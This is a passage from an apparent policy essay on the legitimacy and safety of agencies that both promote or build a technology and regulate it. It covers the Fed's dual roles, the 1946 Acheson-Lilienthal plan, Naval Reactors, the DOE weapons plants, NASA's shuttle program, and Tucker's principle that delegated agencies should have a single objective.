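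Supervision fared less well. Examiners had started lowering the ratings of banks exposed to rising rates as early as the second quarter of 2022, contrary to what Ioannidou's result would suggest, but they did not do the same for banks that relied heavily on uninsured deposits. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings when it failed. Barr's review that April found that supervisors had been slow to make the bank fix its problems, and blamed looser rules and a less assertive culture since 2018. It found no sign that monetary policy had made anyone lenient, but Barr was the Fed's own head of supervision, and an outside review might have been more likely to find one.

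### Why this differs from promoting an industry

A central bank that both sets monetary policy and supervises banks faces a milder conflict than the AEC did. Stable prices and sound banks usually support each other, because inflation makes lending riskier and a banking collapse makes monetary policy much less effective. The AEC wanted more reactors whether or not they made anyone safer, but a central bank has no duty to make banks larger or more numerous unless a legislature adds one, as Britain's Parliament has begun to do.

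Central banks also have more tools than licensing agencies. A central bank can raise rates to deal with inflation and lend to banks to deal with a panic, as the Fed did in March 2023. A licensing agency makes one decision about a reactor, and that decision has to serve both promotion and safety. A central bank's tools do interfere with each other, since a long period of high rates will hurt weak banks however much it lends, but they give officials some way to fight inflation and support banks at the same time.

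Monetary policy and bank supervision also share work, which matters more in the multitask model than shared benefits do. An examiner's report on a bank's bad loans is evidence about both the bank and the economy, and it helps the central bank judge whether the bank would repay an emergency loan.

The most important difference is which functions need protection from politicians. Ministers have little reason to interfere with an agency that promotes aviation, except to ask for more promotion, and a safety regulator mainly needs protection from that pressure. In central banking, both functions face the credible commitment problem, because easy credit from unrestrained banks is as popular before an election as low interest rates. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, a review of Tucker's book by two economists, therefore argues that independence makes sense for both. Cecchetti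 (2017), in *The Relationship between Prudential Supervision and Monetary Policy*, told a House committee that supervisors need independence too.

Independence suits supervision less well than it suits monetary policy, as Money and Banking also concedes. Congress has never said how rare it wants financial crises to be, so nobody can check the Fed's success at preventing them the way they can check its success at controlling inflation. Most of the evidence about individual banks is confidential, and regulators negotiate international standards in private.

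Calomiris (2019) reaches the opposite conclusion from Cecchetti. He suggests that the Fed could protect monetary policy from political interference by giving up some of its independence in regulation. On this view, every controversial decision about a bank gives politicians another reason to attack the whole institution.

### The 2025 order and after

President Trump imposed something like that bargain without asking the Fed. His executive order of 18 February 2025 required independent agencies to submit important regulations for White House review before publishing them, and to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretation of the law. The order exempted the Fed's conduct of monetary policy but applied to its supervision and regulation of banks. Ten days later Barr gave up the post of vice chairman for supervision, which he had held since 2022, to avoid a legal fight over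 whether Trump could remove him. He stayed on as a governor.

The order depends on separating the two functions, which is often possible. Setting interest rates is plainly monetary policy, and telling a failing bank what to do is plainly supervision. But some decisions are both. A capital rule that makes banks lend less slows the economy much as a rate rise does. In November 2025 the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC relaxed a rule on how much capital the largest banks must hold against all their assets, including government bonds, to make those banks more willing to trade the bonds. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had said in May that such a change could lower the government's borrowing costs. Monetary independence is meant to keep politicians from controlling a similar effect.

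Bessent went further in an essay in September 2025. He pointed out that the Fed regulates banks, lends to them and sets the interest rates on which their profits depend, and called this a conflict that blurs accountability and endangers the Fed's independence. He wanted the OCC and the FDIC to lead bank supervision, leaving the Fed with monetary policy, emergency lending and oversight of the financial system as a whole. He also called for an independent review of the entire Fed.

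The conflict he described is real, and Ioannidou's study is the best evidence for it. But the OCC is part of the Treasury, the department Bessent runs, so his plan would remove the influence of monetary policy on supervision while giving elected politicians more influence over it. Goodhart and Schoenmaker thought it at least arguable that supervisors closer to politicians use more public money for bailouts, and they named the OCC as an example. In the table above, countries with separate supervisors used government money about three times as often, which is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't prove it.

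Moving supervision out of the Fed would take an act of Congress, but the administration's appointees can change it a great deal from inside. In October 2025 Bowman told staff that she would cut the Fed's supervision division in Washington by about 30 per cent, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026. The next month the Fed published instructions for examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. Supporters can point out that Silicon Valley Bank had plenty of open supervisory warnings and failed anyway. But a smaller staff might miss the next such bank, and the effects of the changes may not show for years.

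The Supreme Court's rulings of June 2026 did not settle how much regulatory power the Fed's governors may use while the law protects them from dismissal. A president who wants control over bank supervision could therefore argue that the protection does not cover supervision. Congress could avoid that dispute by moving supervision out of the Fed, but it would then have to decide who tells the Fed whether a bank asking for a loan is solvent.

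## Public bodies that build a technology and police it

An agency that regulates technology it builds itself, such as reactors or spacecraft, has to supervise its own work, whereas a central bank supervises banks that other people own. Supervising itself is harder than supervising an industry it has a duty to promote, even if everyone involved is honest.

People who review their own designs tend to miss the same flaws they missed when designing. Suppose designers overlook one serious flaw in ten. If an independent reviewer misses one in ten of those, only one flaw in a hundred gets through. But a reviewer from the same office may share the designers' assumptions, which could hide half of the overlooked flaws from the reviewer too. Then between five and six flaws in a hundred get through, even if nobody lies or gives in to pressure.

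An agency that builds the technology it polices is also responsible for the schedule. If it delays its own rocket, it breaks its promise to Congress and overspends its budget. The manager who would have to order the delay may be the one who made the promise.

Secrecy can prevent outside criticism. Opponents of the AEC's reactor licensing could use hearings, court cases and a published casualty estimate. But governments classify much of what they build themselves, particularly weapons, so neighbours, journalists and university scientists may not know there is anything to criticise.

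### The argument of 1946

The best argument for combining the two jobs dates from March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) advised the US government on how the world could prevent atomic war. It is usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the five consultants who wrote it. Robert Oppenheimer had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three consultants were executives at telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

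The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, in which nations would promise not to make bombs and an international agency would check that they kept the promise. They gave up because the fuel for a power station and the explosive for a bomb come from much the same mines and plants, so inspectors would have to judge what the owners meant to do with the product. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as the accounts and instruments.

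An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the technology. Its staff could not look for a type of factory they had never heard of, and a government that meant to cheat would hide its discoveries. Barnard and colleagues concluded that the controlling agency had to do its own research and be at least as inventive as anyone trying to evade it. They also doubted that able scientists would spend their careers searching for evidence of bad faith. They thought such a job might appeal to the kind of man who had joined the Prohibition squads, and that good people were drawn to growing fields, as they had been to the airlines.

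The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and study atomic explosives so that it would be the first to learn of a new danger. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as small research reactors. The consultants wrote that the authority would have a "dual purpose", to promote atomic energy and to keep it secure.

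A monopoly would make policing simpler. If only the authority could legally mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority could also choose an enrichment method that was easy to audit, or leave a deposit in the ground if its output would be hard to track. Its engineers would visit licensed reactors to give technical advice, and the consultants expected them to learn more that way than formal inspectors would.

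This is a strong argument about catching governments that break the rules. Barnard and colleagues worried that a government would divert material to bombs, which an international authority had no obvious motive to do. They gave much less attention to the authority's own mistakes. They suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee the authority roughly as congressional committees and budget officials oversee American agencies. Like the committees that oversaw the MMS, such a body would probably notice missing money sooner than it noticed a flaw in a reactor's design.

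### What became of the plan

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them, two subjects the consultants had deliberately avoided. Most countries in the General Assembly were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government relied on its Security Council veto to stop measures it disliked, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US energy department. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. The Soviet Union blocked the plan and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

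Congress had meanwhile given both jobs to a national agency, the AEC, and Lilienthal became its first chairman.

The quarrel was about penalties and who would disarm first, so nobody found out whether an authority that ran the world's most dangerous plants would have policed them well. According to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, the IAEA relies on the inspections the consultants thought inadequate. Events in Iraq partly vindicated the consultants. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the Americans had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. IAEA staff had regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing wrong. But their main handicap was that they could normally see only what Iraq declared, so they needed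 wider rights of access more than an enrichment plant of their own.

One part of the argument still holds. A regulator needs people who know the technology at first hand and can follow it as it changes, and supporters of a state AGI project could make the same point today. But a regulator can also get such people by running laboratories and hiring engineers from industry, so it does not have to own the plants.

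Owning the plants might even have made one of the authority's hardest judgements worse. Barnard and colleagues thought the authority could safely lease plutonium to private power stations after "denaturing" it, or mixing in another form of plutonium to make it unsuitable for bombs. They warned that new discoveries might move the line between safe and dangerous. In 1962 the United States exploded a test bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium, which showed that denaturing gave much less protection than they had hoped. By then the authority might have been leasing plutonium to power stations in dozens of countries, and it would have had to declare these customers dangerous.

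### The Navy's reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy, both builds and polices a dangerous technology, and has an excellent record. It is responsible for the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, from research and design to the disposal of their waste. The NRC does not license these reactors, although it has advised on their designs. Much of the public evidence about how the office works comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), because the board, while investigating the space shuttle disaster, looked for organisations that NASA could copy.

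By 2003 the Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The civilian industry had accumulated about 2,900 and had melted one core, at Three Mile Island. At the civilian accident rate, the Navy could have expected about two such accidents and would have had roughly a 15 per cent chance of avoiding them all. Its record is good evidence of a safer programme, but luck could still explain it. Naval reactors are also smaller, and the Navy chooses and trains every operator.

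The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put the most weight on the office's *technical authority*. Only the engineers who write a safety requirement can waive it, and programme managers, not these engineers, are responsible for a ship's cost and delivery date. The Navy divided responsibility similarly in SUBSAFE, a programme to keep submarines from flooding, which the board found relatively immune to budget pressure.

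Long tenure makes this authority more credible. The director serves for at least eight years, so an admiral who approves a doubtful design will probably still be in the job when it goes to sea. Hyman Rickover, who founded the programme, led it for more than three decades and joined the first sea trials of most of its submarines. One office also handles each reactor for its whole life, so nobody can pass a defect on to another agency.

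The office also tries to make sure it hears bad news. Contractors must put their recommendations in writing, and if nobody dissents, managers must examine the proposal critically themselves. From 1996 to 2003, the office taught more than 5,000 of its people about another agency's accident, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

Naval Reactors' clean record on reactor accidents does not include some deaths at sea. The submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a burst pipe had probably sprayed seawater on electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, leaving the crew without the power to drive the boat to the surface. A reactor shutting down as designed does not count as an accident, but the rules for restarting it may have affected the crew's chances of survival. Naval Reactors later changed its restart procedure, and the Navy started its submarine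 safety program, SUBSAFE, within two months of the sinking.

The Soviet Navy had the same basic arrangement and a much worse safety record. In 1961, soon after the navy rushed the submarine K-19 into service, its reactor lost cooling, and eight of the men who improvised a repair died of radiation within weeks. Another reactor accident killed nine men in 1968, and an explosion during refuelling killed ten in 1985. The Soviet state hid these accidents for years. Combining the two jobs was therefore not enough to make the American programme safe, and its safety was due to the way Rickover and his successors ran it.

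### The weapons plants

The AEC and later the Department of Energy were responsible for producing American nuclear weapons and also set the safety rules at weapons plants such as Hanford in Washington state, Rocky Flats in Colorado and Savannah River in South Carolina. Companies ran the plants under contract. The government usually protected these contractors from the cost of accidents, and during the Cold War it judged them mostly by how much plutonium and how many bomb parts they delivered.

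Hanford's early plutonium plants released about 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, mostly between 1944 and 1947, compared with fewer than 20 from the Three Mile Island accident. In December 1949 Hanford's operators deliberately released thousands of curies in one night, in an experiment connected with detecting Soviet plants. People who lived downwind and drank local milk learned of the releases in 1986, when the energy department published about 19,000 pages of documents under public pressure. At Oak Ridge, workers lost track of roughly two million pounds of mercury in the 1950s and 1960s, and some of it reached a creek that runs through the town. The government disclosed the scale of the loss in 1983, after a local newspaper asked for a secret report.

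Private factories also dumped poison in the 1940s and 1950s, when few environmental laws existed to stop them, so the clearer evidence against self-regulation comes from the years after Congress had passed such laws. The energy department claimed that its weapons sites were exempt from the main hazardous waste law until a federal court ruled against it in 1984. In June 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, one of the department's weapons plants. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

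The Department of Energy protected reactor safety no better than it protected the land and water. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the energy secretary asked a National Academy of Sciences panel to examine the department's production reactors. The panel found that the department relied too heavily on its contractors for safety. In August 1988, operators at Savannah River restarted a reactor despite readings they could not explain. Congressional committees then published a company memo that listed 30 serious incidents at the site over about three decades, most of them unknown to the public. By the end of that summer, all the site's reactors had stopped.

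Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988. The president appoints its five members, who can enter nuclear weapons plants, demand documents and send recommendations to the secretary of energy. The secretary must accept or reject the recommendations in public, but the board cannot give orders or issue fines. Congress wanted an outside critic but did not want to give anyone outside the department the power to halt weapons production.

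The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's oversight of the Department of Energy depends on the department giving it access to information and buildings. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed this access, and Congress had to restate the board's rights in law the next year. In the 1990s an advisory committee recommended that outside agencies regulate the department's nuclear sites. The department announced that it would hand nuclear safety over to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and ran trials, but dropped the idea in 1999.

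The department now estimates that the cleanup will cost more than $500 billion. An outside regulator in the 1950s would have had a reason to ask where the waste was going while there was less of it. Regulation would not have avoided the whole cost, because making plutonium quickly was bound to produce some of the waste.

### The space shuttle

NASA built the shuttle, flew it and decided whether it was safe to fly. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle came apart on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. NASA appointed the panel that investigated the accident. Defense Daily's *"This is a dangerous precedent," says Jim Hall, former Safety Board chairman* compared this to an airline choosing the investigators of its own crash. The panel nonetheless criticized NASA harshly.

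Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years. Each safe landing made the next strike look more like a maintenance problem, although no test had shown that the wing could withstand one. When engineers asked for pictures of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. The board thought the managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

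NASA had a safety staff, but the shuttle programme bought its services, so the programme's budget determined how much safety work it could afford. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official held four safety roles across the programme, the centre and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The programme also granted its own waivers of the design rules. Its engineers had listed 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them were flying under waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

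Outsiders had repeatedly pointed out this weakness. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress ordered NASA to set up separate safety offices, but the programmes kept funding them. In 1986 the commission on the Challenger accident called for a safety office with direct authority, but NASA gave the office it created little authority. Congress's auditors found in 1990 that NASA's safety organisation was neither independent nor effective, and reviews in 1999 and 2002 reached similar conclusions.

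The Columbia board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority along the lines of Naval Reactors. It would write the technical standards, grant all waivers, decide what counted as an abnormal event and check each launch independently. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's cost or schedule. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003) records that the agency had been studying the Navy's methods since August 2002. In its follow-up to the accident, NASA accepted that its safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence".

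Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the investigation, wanted a permanent rule because he expected good intentions to fade. He warned Congress, SpaceNews reported, that cost and schedule pressures would return within 12 to 18 months, and that NASA should not then have to rely on top managers stepping in. NASA did set up a technical authority, though it later spread the role among the engineering and safety chiefs at its field centres. In June 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety both formally declared the next shuttle unready because foam could still come off the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, and the shuttle landed safely. Under the new arrangement, the objection was recorded and reached Griffin, but he still made the final decision while being responsible for both schedule and safety.

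Besides the Navy, the board also used the Aerospace Corporation as a model. This non-profit body, which the US government funds, checks Air Force launches from the design stage onwards but does not build the rockets. It had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and it had no stake in a launch date. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for launches the corporation had checked, against 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. The comparison overstates the corporation's effect, since the Air Force could spend more on each rocket and used proven models. Still, its reviewers kept up with the technology without owning the programme, which answers the worry of 1946 about ignorant inspectors.

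### Telephones

Governments have formally agreed to ban self-regulation in one industry, telecommunications. In much of the world, a single ministry or state company used to run the telephone network and decide who else could offer a service or connect equipment to it. When countries opened these markets in the 1990s, new companies feared that their largest competitor would write their rules. World Trade Organization members negotiated the Reference Paper on basic telecommunications, and most of the 69 governments in the talks had accepted all or part of it by the time their commitments took effect in 1998. The paper requires a regulator to be "separate from, and not accountable to, any supplier of basic telecommunications services", and to make decisions that are impartial towards everyone in the market.

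The rule allows a government to own the telephone company and appoint the regulator, as many do, so a finance minister who wants a large dividend can still influence both. It protects competitors, who know when the regulator has treated them unfairly and can ask their own governments to bring a trade case. A similar rule would not protect the neighbours of a secret weapons plant in this way, because the plant has no competitor to complain on their behalf.

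### Four features compared

| Case | Outside inspection | Who could stop work | Secrecy | How quickly errors showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Advice from civilian experts, no licence | Engineers with no duty to meet cost or schedule | High | Often at once, to the crew |
| Weapons plants before 1988 | Very little | The department and the contractors running production | High | After years or decades |
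| Space shuttle before 2003 | Advisory panels and auditors | Managers responsible for the schedule | Low | A lost shuttle at once, but foam damage looked harmless for 22 years |
| Telephone companies under the trade rule | A separate regulator | The regulator or a court | Low | Quickly, through complaints |

Naval Reactors and the weapons plants shared a parent agency, a military customer and heavy secrecy, and neither had much outside inspection. Their safety records differed so much that secrecy and the lack of inspectors cannot fully explain them. One difference is who bore the consequences of a mistake. Sailors live close to the reactor, and an accident could have closed foreign ports to the fleet, so the Navy had its own reasons to prevent one. Hanford's iodine releases harmed people off the site who did not know about them, and the plant's managers could meet every production target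 while this went on.

NASA's failures were public and several expert reviews had identified its weak safety organisation, so neither secrecy nor a lack of advice caused its problems. But none of the reviewers could stop a launch. The 2002 review suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each flight, so that a launch would need its consent. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no such veto either, but the energy department must answer it in public, which makes its warnings harder to ignore.

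These are a few famous cases, and the Columbia board chose the Navy as a model because the Navy had succeeded. The Soviet accidents show how much depends on the people in charge and on the pressure to deliver quickly. Long tenure can protect a bad leader as well as a good one, particularly where secrecy keeps outsiders from telling the difference.

The Navy's method also depends on errors that engineers can recognise. Naval Reactors could learn from pumps, valves and operators that failed in small ways thousands of times before any of them caused a disaster. The shuttle flew only 113 times in its first 22 years, and its managers took near misses as proof of safety. A technical authority would have had the same few flights to learn from, but it could have ordered the test that the Columbia board ran after the accident, in which foam fired at a wing panel knocked a hole in it.

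## The single-objective principle of legitimate delegation

The engineers who enforce the Navy's reactor rules are not responsible for ships' schedules, and the Columbia board admired that arrangement because it worked. Legitimacy is another reason to limit an agency's goals. Even if an agency with two unranked goals balanced them wisely every year, its unelected officials would still be deciding how much danger the public should accept in return for growth.

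### Who chooses between the goals

Imagine that a regulator can follow one of four licensing policies, with these invented results:

| Policy | Expected deaths a year | New designs approved a year |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 10 |
| Moderate | 3 | 20 |
| Loose | 6 | 30 |
| Wasteful | 6 | 15 |

A law that requires the regulator to promote the industry and protect the public rules out only the wasteful policy, because the loose policy produces twice as many designs for the same number of deaths. Officials could adopt the strict policy, their successors could switch to the loose one, and both groups would have obeyed the law. The choice between those two policies depends on whether 20 more designs are worth five more deaths a year. Engineers can estimate the deaths, but they have no special knowledge of how many lives the designs are worth. Elections exist partly to settle such disagreements.

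Now suppose the law allows at most four deaths a year and asks for as many designs as possible within that limit. Only the moderate policy satisfies this law. Legislators have made the value judgement in public, and officials use their expertise to work out which policies stay within the limit.

Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, built a theory of delegation on this difference. He is concerned with legitimacy, the public's acceptance of a system of government, which helps the system survive its inevitable failures. Voters angry about a recession can vote out the government and keep the constitution, but they cannot vote out the head of a central bank, so their anger may turn against the system itself.

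Tucker argues in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that expertise, the usual defence of independent agencies, does not by itself justify them, because an expert body could publish its advice and leave the decision to a politician. Officials may work less hard on advice that a minister can ignore, but that is a drawback of democratic control and not obviously a reason to end it. Tucker thinks the best reason for independence is the credible commitment problem, and it applies only where the goal is clear. Officials' reputations depend on achieving the goal, so they keep to a policy that politicians would abandon, but this works only if others can check whether the goal has been achieved.

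In BloombergQuint's 2018 interview *A Central Banker's Plea for Less Power*, Tucker complained that officials with several vague objectives are "basically deciding high policy" when they trade one off against another. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, must protect investors, keep markets fair and efficient, and help companies raise capital. Tucker noted that President Trump had appointed a chairman who planned to emphasise raising capital. The commission's priorities could therefore change without a vote in Congress.

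The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of the book, describes another of his examples, the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Congress created it in July 2008 to oversee Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee home loans. The agency had to extend home ownership, limit risk and protect the financial system. Easier loans serve the first goal but endanger the other two. At the time of the review, the president could dismiss the agency's single head only for cause, and the agency needed no money from Congress, so elected politicians had little say in how it balanced these goals. The Supreme Court ended the head's protection from dismissal without cause in 2021.

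### Tucker's rules

Tucker reserves his strictest rules for agencies that control their own policy tools, have leaders with secure jobs and do not depend on an annual budget vote. By that test the Fed was independent in 2018, but the SEC and the FTC were not, because Congress voted on their budgets every year.

The rules, which Money and Banking reprints from the book, start with whether to delegate at all. Legislators should give a task to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if all of these conditions hold:

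- They can specify the goal.
- The public's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
- Politicians would have trouble committing to a settled policy.
- The available tools should work, and outside experts exist who can judge their use.
- Officials will not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values.
- The legislature can oversee the agency properly.
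- Society can give officials enough esteem to make them care about achieving the goal.

When the legislature delegates, it must set an objective that somebody can monitor and that the public can broadly understand. If it sets several, they must be *lexicographic*, meaning ranked so that a lower objective matters only when the options do equally well on every higher one. The European Union's treaties come close to this. They require the European Central Bank to keep prices stable, and to support the Union's other economic policies only where that does not prejudice price stability.

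The legislature sets the agency's goal, and the agency chooses how to meet it. The economist Diane Coyle objected that letting legislators change an agency's operating rules whenever they liked would bring back the temptations that independence removes. Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, replied that Tucker wants politicians to choose the inflation target and experts to choose how to reach it. A politician could hardly change the target fast enough to win an election.

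Tucker treats *missions* differently from objectives. A mission is a whole job, such as setting interest rates or supervising banks. An independent agency may have several missions if they are intrinsically connected, if each faces a credible commitment problem and passes the other tests, and if combining them gives materially better results. Each mission must then have its own objectives and policy committee. Most members of each committee should sit on no other, while a minority sit on all of them. A nine-member interest rate committee might have five members with no other job and four who also supervise banks. The four could warn their colleagues about weak banks but not outvote them.

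The separate committees guard against the tendency to favour the most visible job. Tucker cites Holmstrom and Milgrom on this tendency, and his example is the Fed under Alan Greenspan, its chairman from 1987 to 2006. *Unified versus Divided Political Authority* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) finds a similar problem in a model of elected politicians. One politician in charge of several tasks works harder in total than separate officeholders would, but divides the effort in a way that matches voters' wishes less well. Voters also learn more about that politician, but cannot use the information as flexibly.

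Tucker permits an agency to have two goals if the legislature ranks them, and two jobs if a separate committee does each. He objects to one insulated board that holds two unranked goals and settles the balance between them itself. In *How can central banks deliver credible commitment and be ‘emergency institutions’?*, he assumes that a central bank must be predictable in normal times and inventive in a crisis, and asks only how one institution can do both.

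He also accepts that a legislature could bring some agencies within the rules by clarifying their goals, while others have tasks that no redrafting would make suitable for delegation. Society also loses out when politicians keep a task that would pass the tests.

Even the Fed fails a strict reading of the single-objective principle, since Congress has never ranked stable prices against high employment. Money and Banking still defends the Fed's independence in monetary policy, partly because the Fed has publicly interpreted its goals in a way that outsiders can monitor. That defence weakens the principle considerably, because the Fed itself chose its 2 per cent inflation target.

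### "Highest priority" and a strict ranking

The 1996 clause that made safety and security the FAA's "highest priorities" does little to settle which of the four licensing policies an official should choose. An official who thinks preventing one death a year is worth six new designs will choose the strict policy, one who thinks it is worth four will choose the moderate policy, and one who thinks it is worth three will choose the loose policy. All three value preventing a death more than a new design, so each could sincerely claim to put safety first.

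A lexicographic ranking of safety over development needs a point at which the agency has met its safety goal. Without one, development either never counts, because somebody can always make flying a little safer, or counts whenever officials decide that flying is safe enough. Congress never named that point, so a committee can criticise the balance the FAA strikes but cannot show that the agency missed its goal.

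The FAA's space office comes closer to ranking its goals, although Congress still tells it to promote launches. It can encourage any launch that stays within a numerical limit on expected casualties. But the FAA, not Congress, set that limit, and engineers estimate expected casualties with models, so outsiders would have trouble checking whether a launch was within the limit.

Airline safety would be hard to monitor even if Congress set a numerical target, because fatal accidents are too rare for a year's total to show whether the agency had met it. Inflation figures are much less noisy, which is one reason central banks fit Tucker's rules better than safety regulators do.

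His strictest rules do not apply to the FAA, which belongs to the Department of Transportation. The Secretary approves its most expensive rules, and the president can dismiss the Secretary, so voters can hold someone responsible for the balance. The clause's vagueness would matter more if Congress freed the agency from that control.

### Which tasks suit unelected officials

Alesina and Tabellini (2004), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, asked which tasks a society should give to unelected officials if both officials and politicians look after their own careers. In their model, the politician wants re-election, so the results only need to be better than what voters expect from a replacement. The official wants a reputation for talent, so every improvement in results helps.

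The published version, by Alesina and Tabellini in 2007, makes the result of a policy the sum of the policymaker's talent, effort and luck. Outsiders see only the total. Let V be the variance of talent and N the variance of luck. If the two jobs are equally rewarding, each person works until the cost of a little more effort reaches

official: V / (V + N)

politician: 1 / √(2π(V + N))

Suppose this cost equals the effort already made, so the formulas give effort directly. When V and N are both 1, the official's effort is 0.50 and the politician's is 0.28. If V falls to 0.25, so that candidates differ little in talent, the official's effort drops to 0.20 and the politician's rises to 0.36. Officials therefore suit technical tasks, where ability varies a lot.

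An official's performance has to be judged by a measure set in advance, whereas voters can judge a politician on whatever has come to matter since the last election. Alesina and Tabellini give foreign policy as an example of a task for politicians, because American preferences may have changed substantially after 11 September 2001. The second part of *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (2008), which covers several tasks, concludes that politicians are better where the public's preferences are uncertain, or where good policy means combining measures and compensating the losers. It concludes that officials are better where politicians are short-sighted or vested interests have large stakes.

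These results suggest that, in regulating a powerful industry, officials are better suited to enforcing a safety limit against a company with a lot to lose, while politicians are better suited to deciding how much safety to give up for growth. Opinions on that tradeoff change, and the people who bear the risk may need compensation.

Politicians do not necessarily divide the work that way. Alesina and Tabellini (2005) concluded in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* that the tasks politicians delegate generally differ from the ones society would want them to delegate. Their earlier paper explains that politicians keep tasks that bring votes or campaign money, and delegate risky ones so that they can blame officials for failures. A vague mandate makes this easier, because officials have to guess what Congress wanted and can be blamed for guessing wrong.

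### When a narrow mandate lasts

*On the Optimal Allocation of Policy-Making* (Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet, 2024) compares a legislature with an agency under a mandate. In the model, two parties take turns in power and shocks change the best policy. Society sets limits on policy beforehand. The party controlling the agency must stay within these limits, but in the legislature the party in power may go outside them if the other party agrees.

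Suppose, for example, that policy is a number, such as the change in a spending programme, and that the law initially sets it at 0. In normal years one party wants −1 and the other wants 1. One year in ten brings a crisis, in which they want 5 and 7. The public always wants the midpoint between the two parties' positions. In normal years the legislature stays at 0 because the parties cannot agree on a change, and in a crisis they agree to move to 5 or 7. The agency must stay at 0 even in a crisis. If harm is the square of the distance from what the public wants, the average harm is 0.1 under the legislature and 3.6 under the agency.

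Now suppose that both parties want 5 more than is good for the public, perhaps because the same donors fund them. The best number is −5 in normal years and 1 in a crisis, so the law sets the number at −5. Both parties prefer to spend more, so the legislature abandons that figure at once. Average harm rises to 26 under the legislature but stays at 3.6 under the agency.

Dovis and colleagues prove a more general version. A legislature does better than an agency when politicians' bias is small compared with the disagreement between the parties. When the bias is large, an agency does better, but its mandate should be narrow. They therefore warn against widening an agency's mandate to get around a deadlocked legislature, for example by giving central banks goals on climate or inequality. In their model, deadlock is often useful because it keeps policy from swinging with every change of government.

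Politicians who write a narrow mandate can also repeal it. In the example, both parties would gain by abolishing the −5, and Dovis and colleagues show that a mandate against this kind of bias is not credible. The result changes if the bias comes from the credible commitment problem. Once firms have set wages expecting low inflation, a government can reduce unemployment for a while by creating more inflation. Firms foresee this and set higher wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the jobs. This leaves both parties worse off, so before firms set wages, both want a rule that binds them. If the temptation to inflate is strong enough, the narrow mandate lasts.

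The same reasoning may apply to a law that puts safety first. Legislators who fear that their own impatience will cause a disaster have a reason to limit their power to weaken the law, but those who just favour an industry will keep loosening it. Congress's 2018 instruction to the FAA to reduce certification delays looks more like favouring the industry, though members may have believed that faster reviews could be just as safe.

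The model supports Tucker only indirectly, because its narrow mandates are those that permit a small range of policies, not those with few goals. But two unranked goals make a mandate wide in that sense, since three of the four licensing policies would comply. In the model, the party in power chooses the agency's head, which suggests that a precise mandate can restrain even an agency that is not independent. That matters more in the United States now that presidents can dismiss the heads of most agencies, though such restraint requires courts willing to enforce the mandate.

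A mandate may also hold for some years and then fail. *Accounting for Credibility* (Bocola, Chaumont and colleagues, 2026) models an economy that moves between periods when the central bank keeps its commitment and periods when the government's budget authorities interfere. The paper uses this model to interpret the history of Colombia, Chile and the United States.

### Objections

Almost every agency has several goals. According to The American Interest, Tucker admits that legislators nearly always ignore the requirement of a clear one. A rule that condemns most existing regulators might be too demanding. Tucker offers it as a guide for reform, and he accepts an agency with several goals if elected politicians keep enough control over it. He says the SEC is rightly not fully insulated from politics, because it has to trade off competing values. But he also thinks its closeness to politics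 makes it a less credible guardian of financial stability, so political control brings back the problem that independence was supposed to solve.

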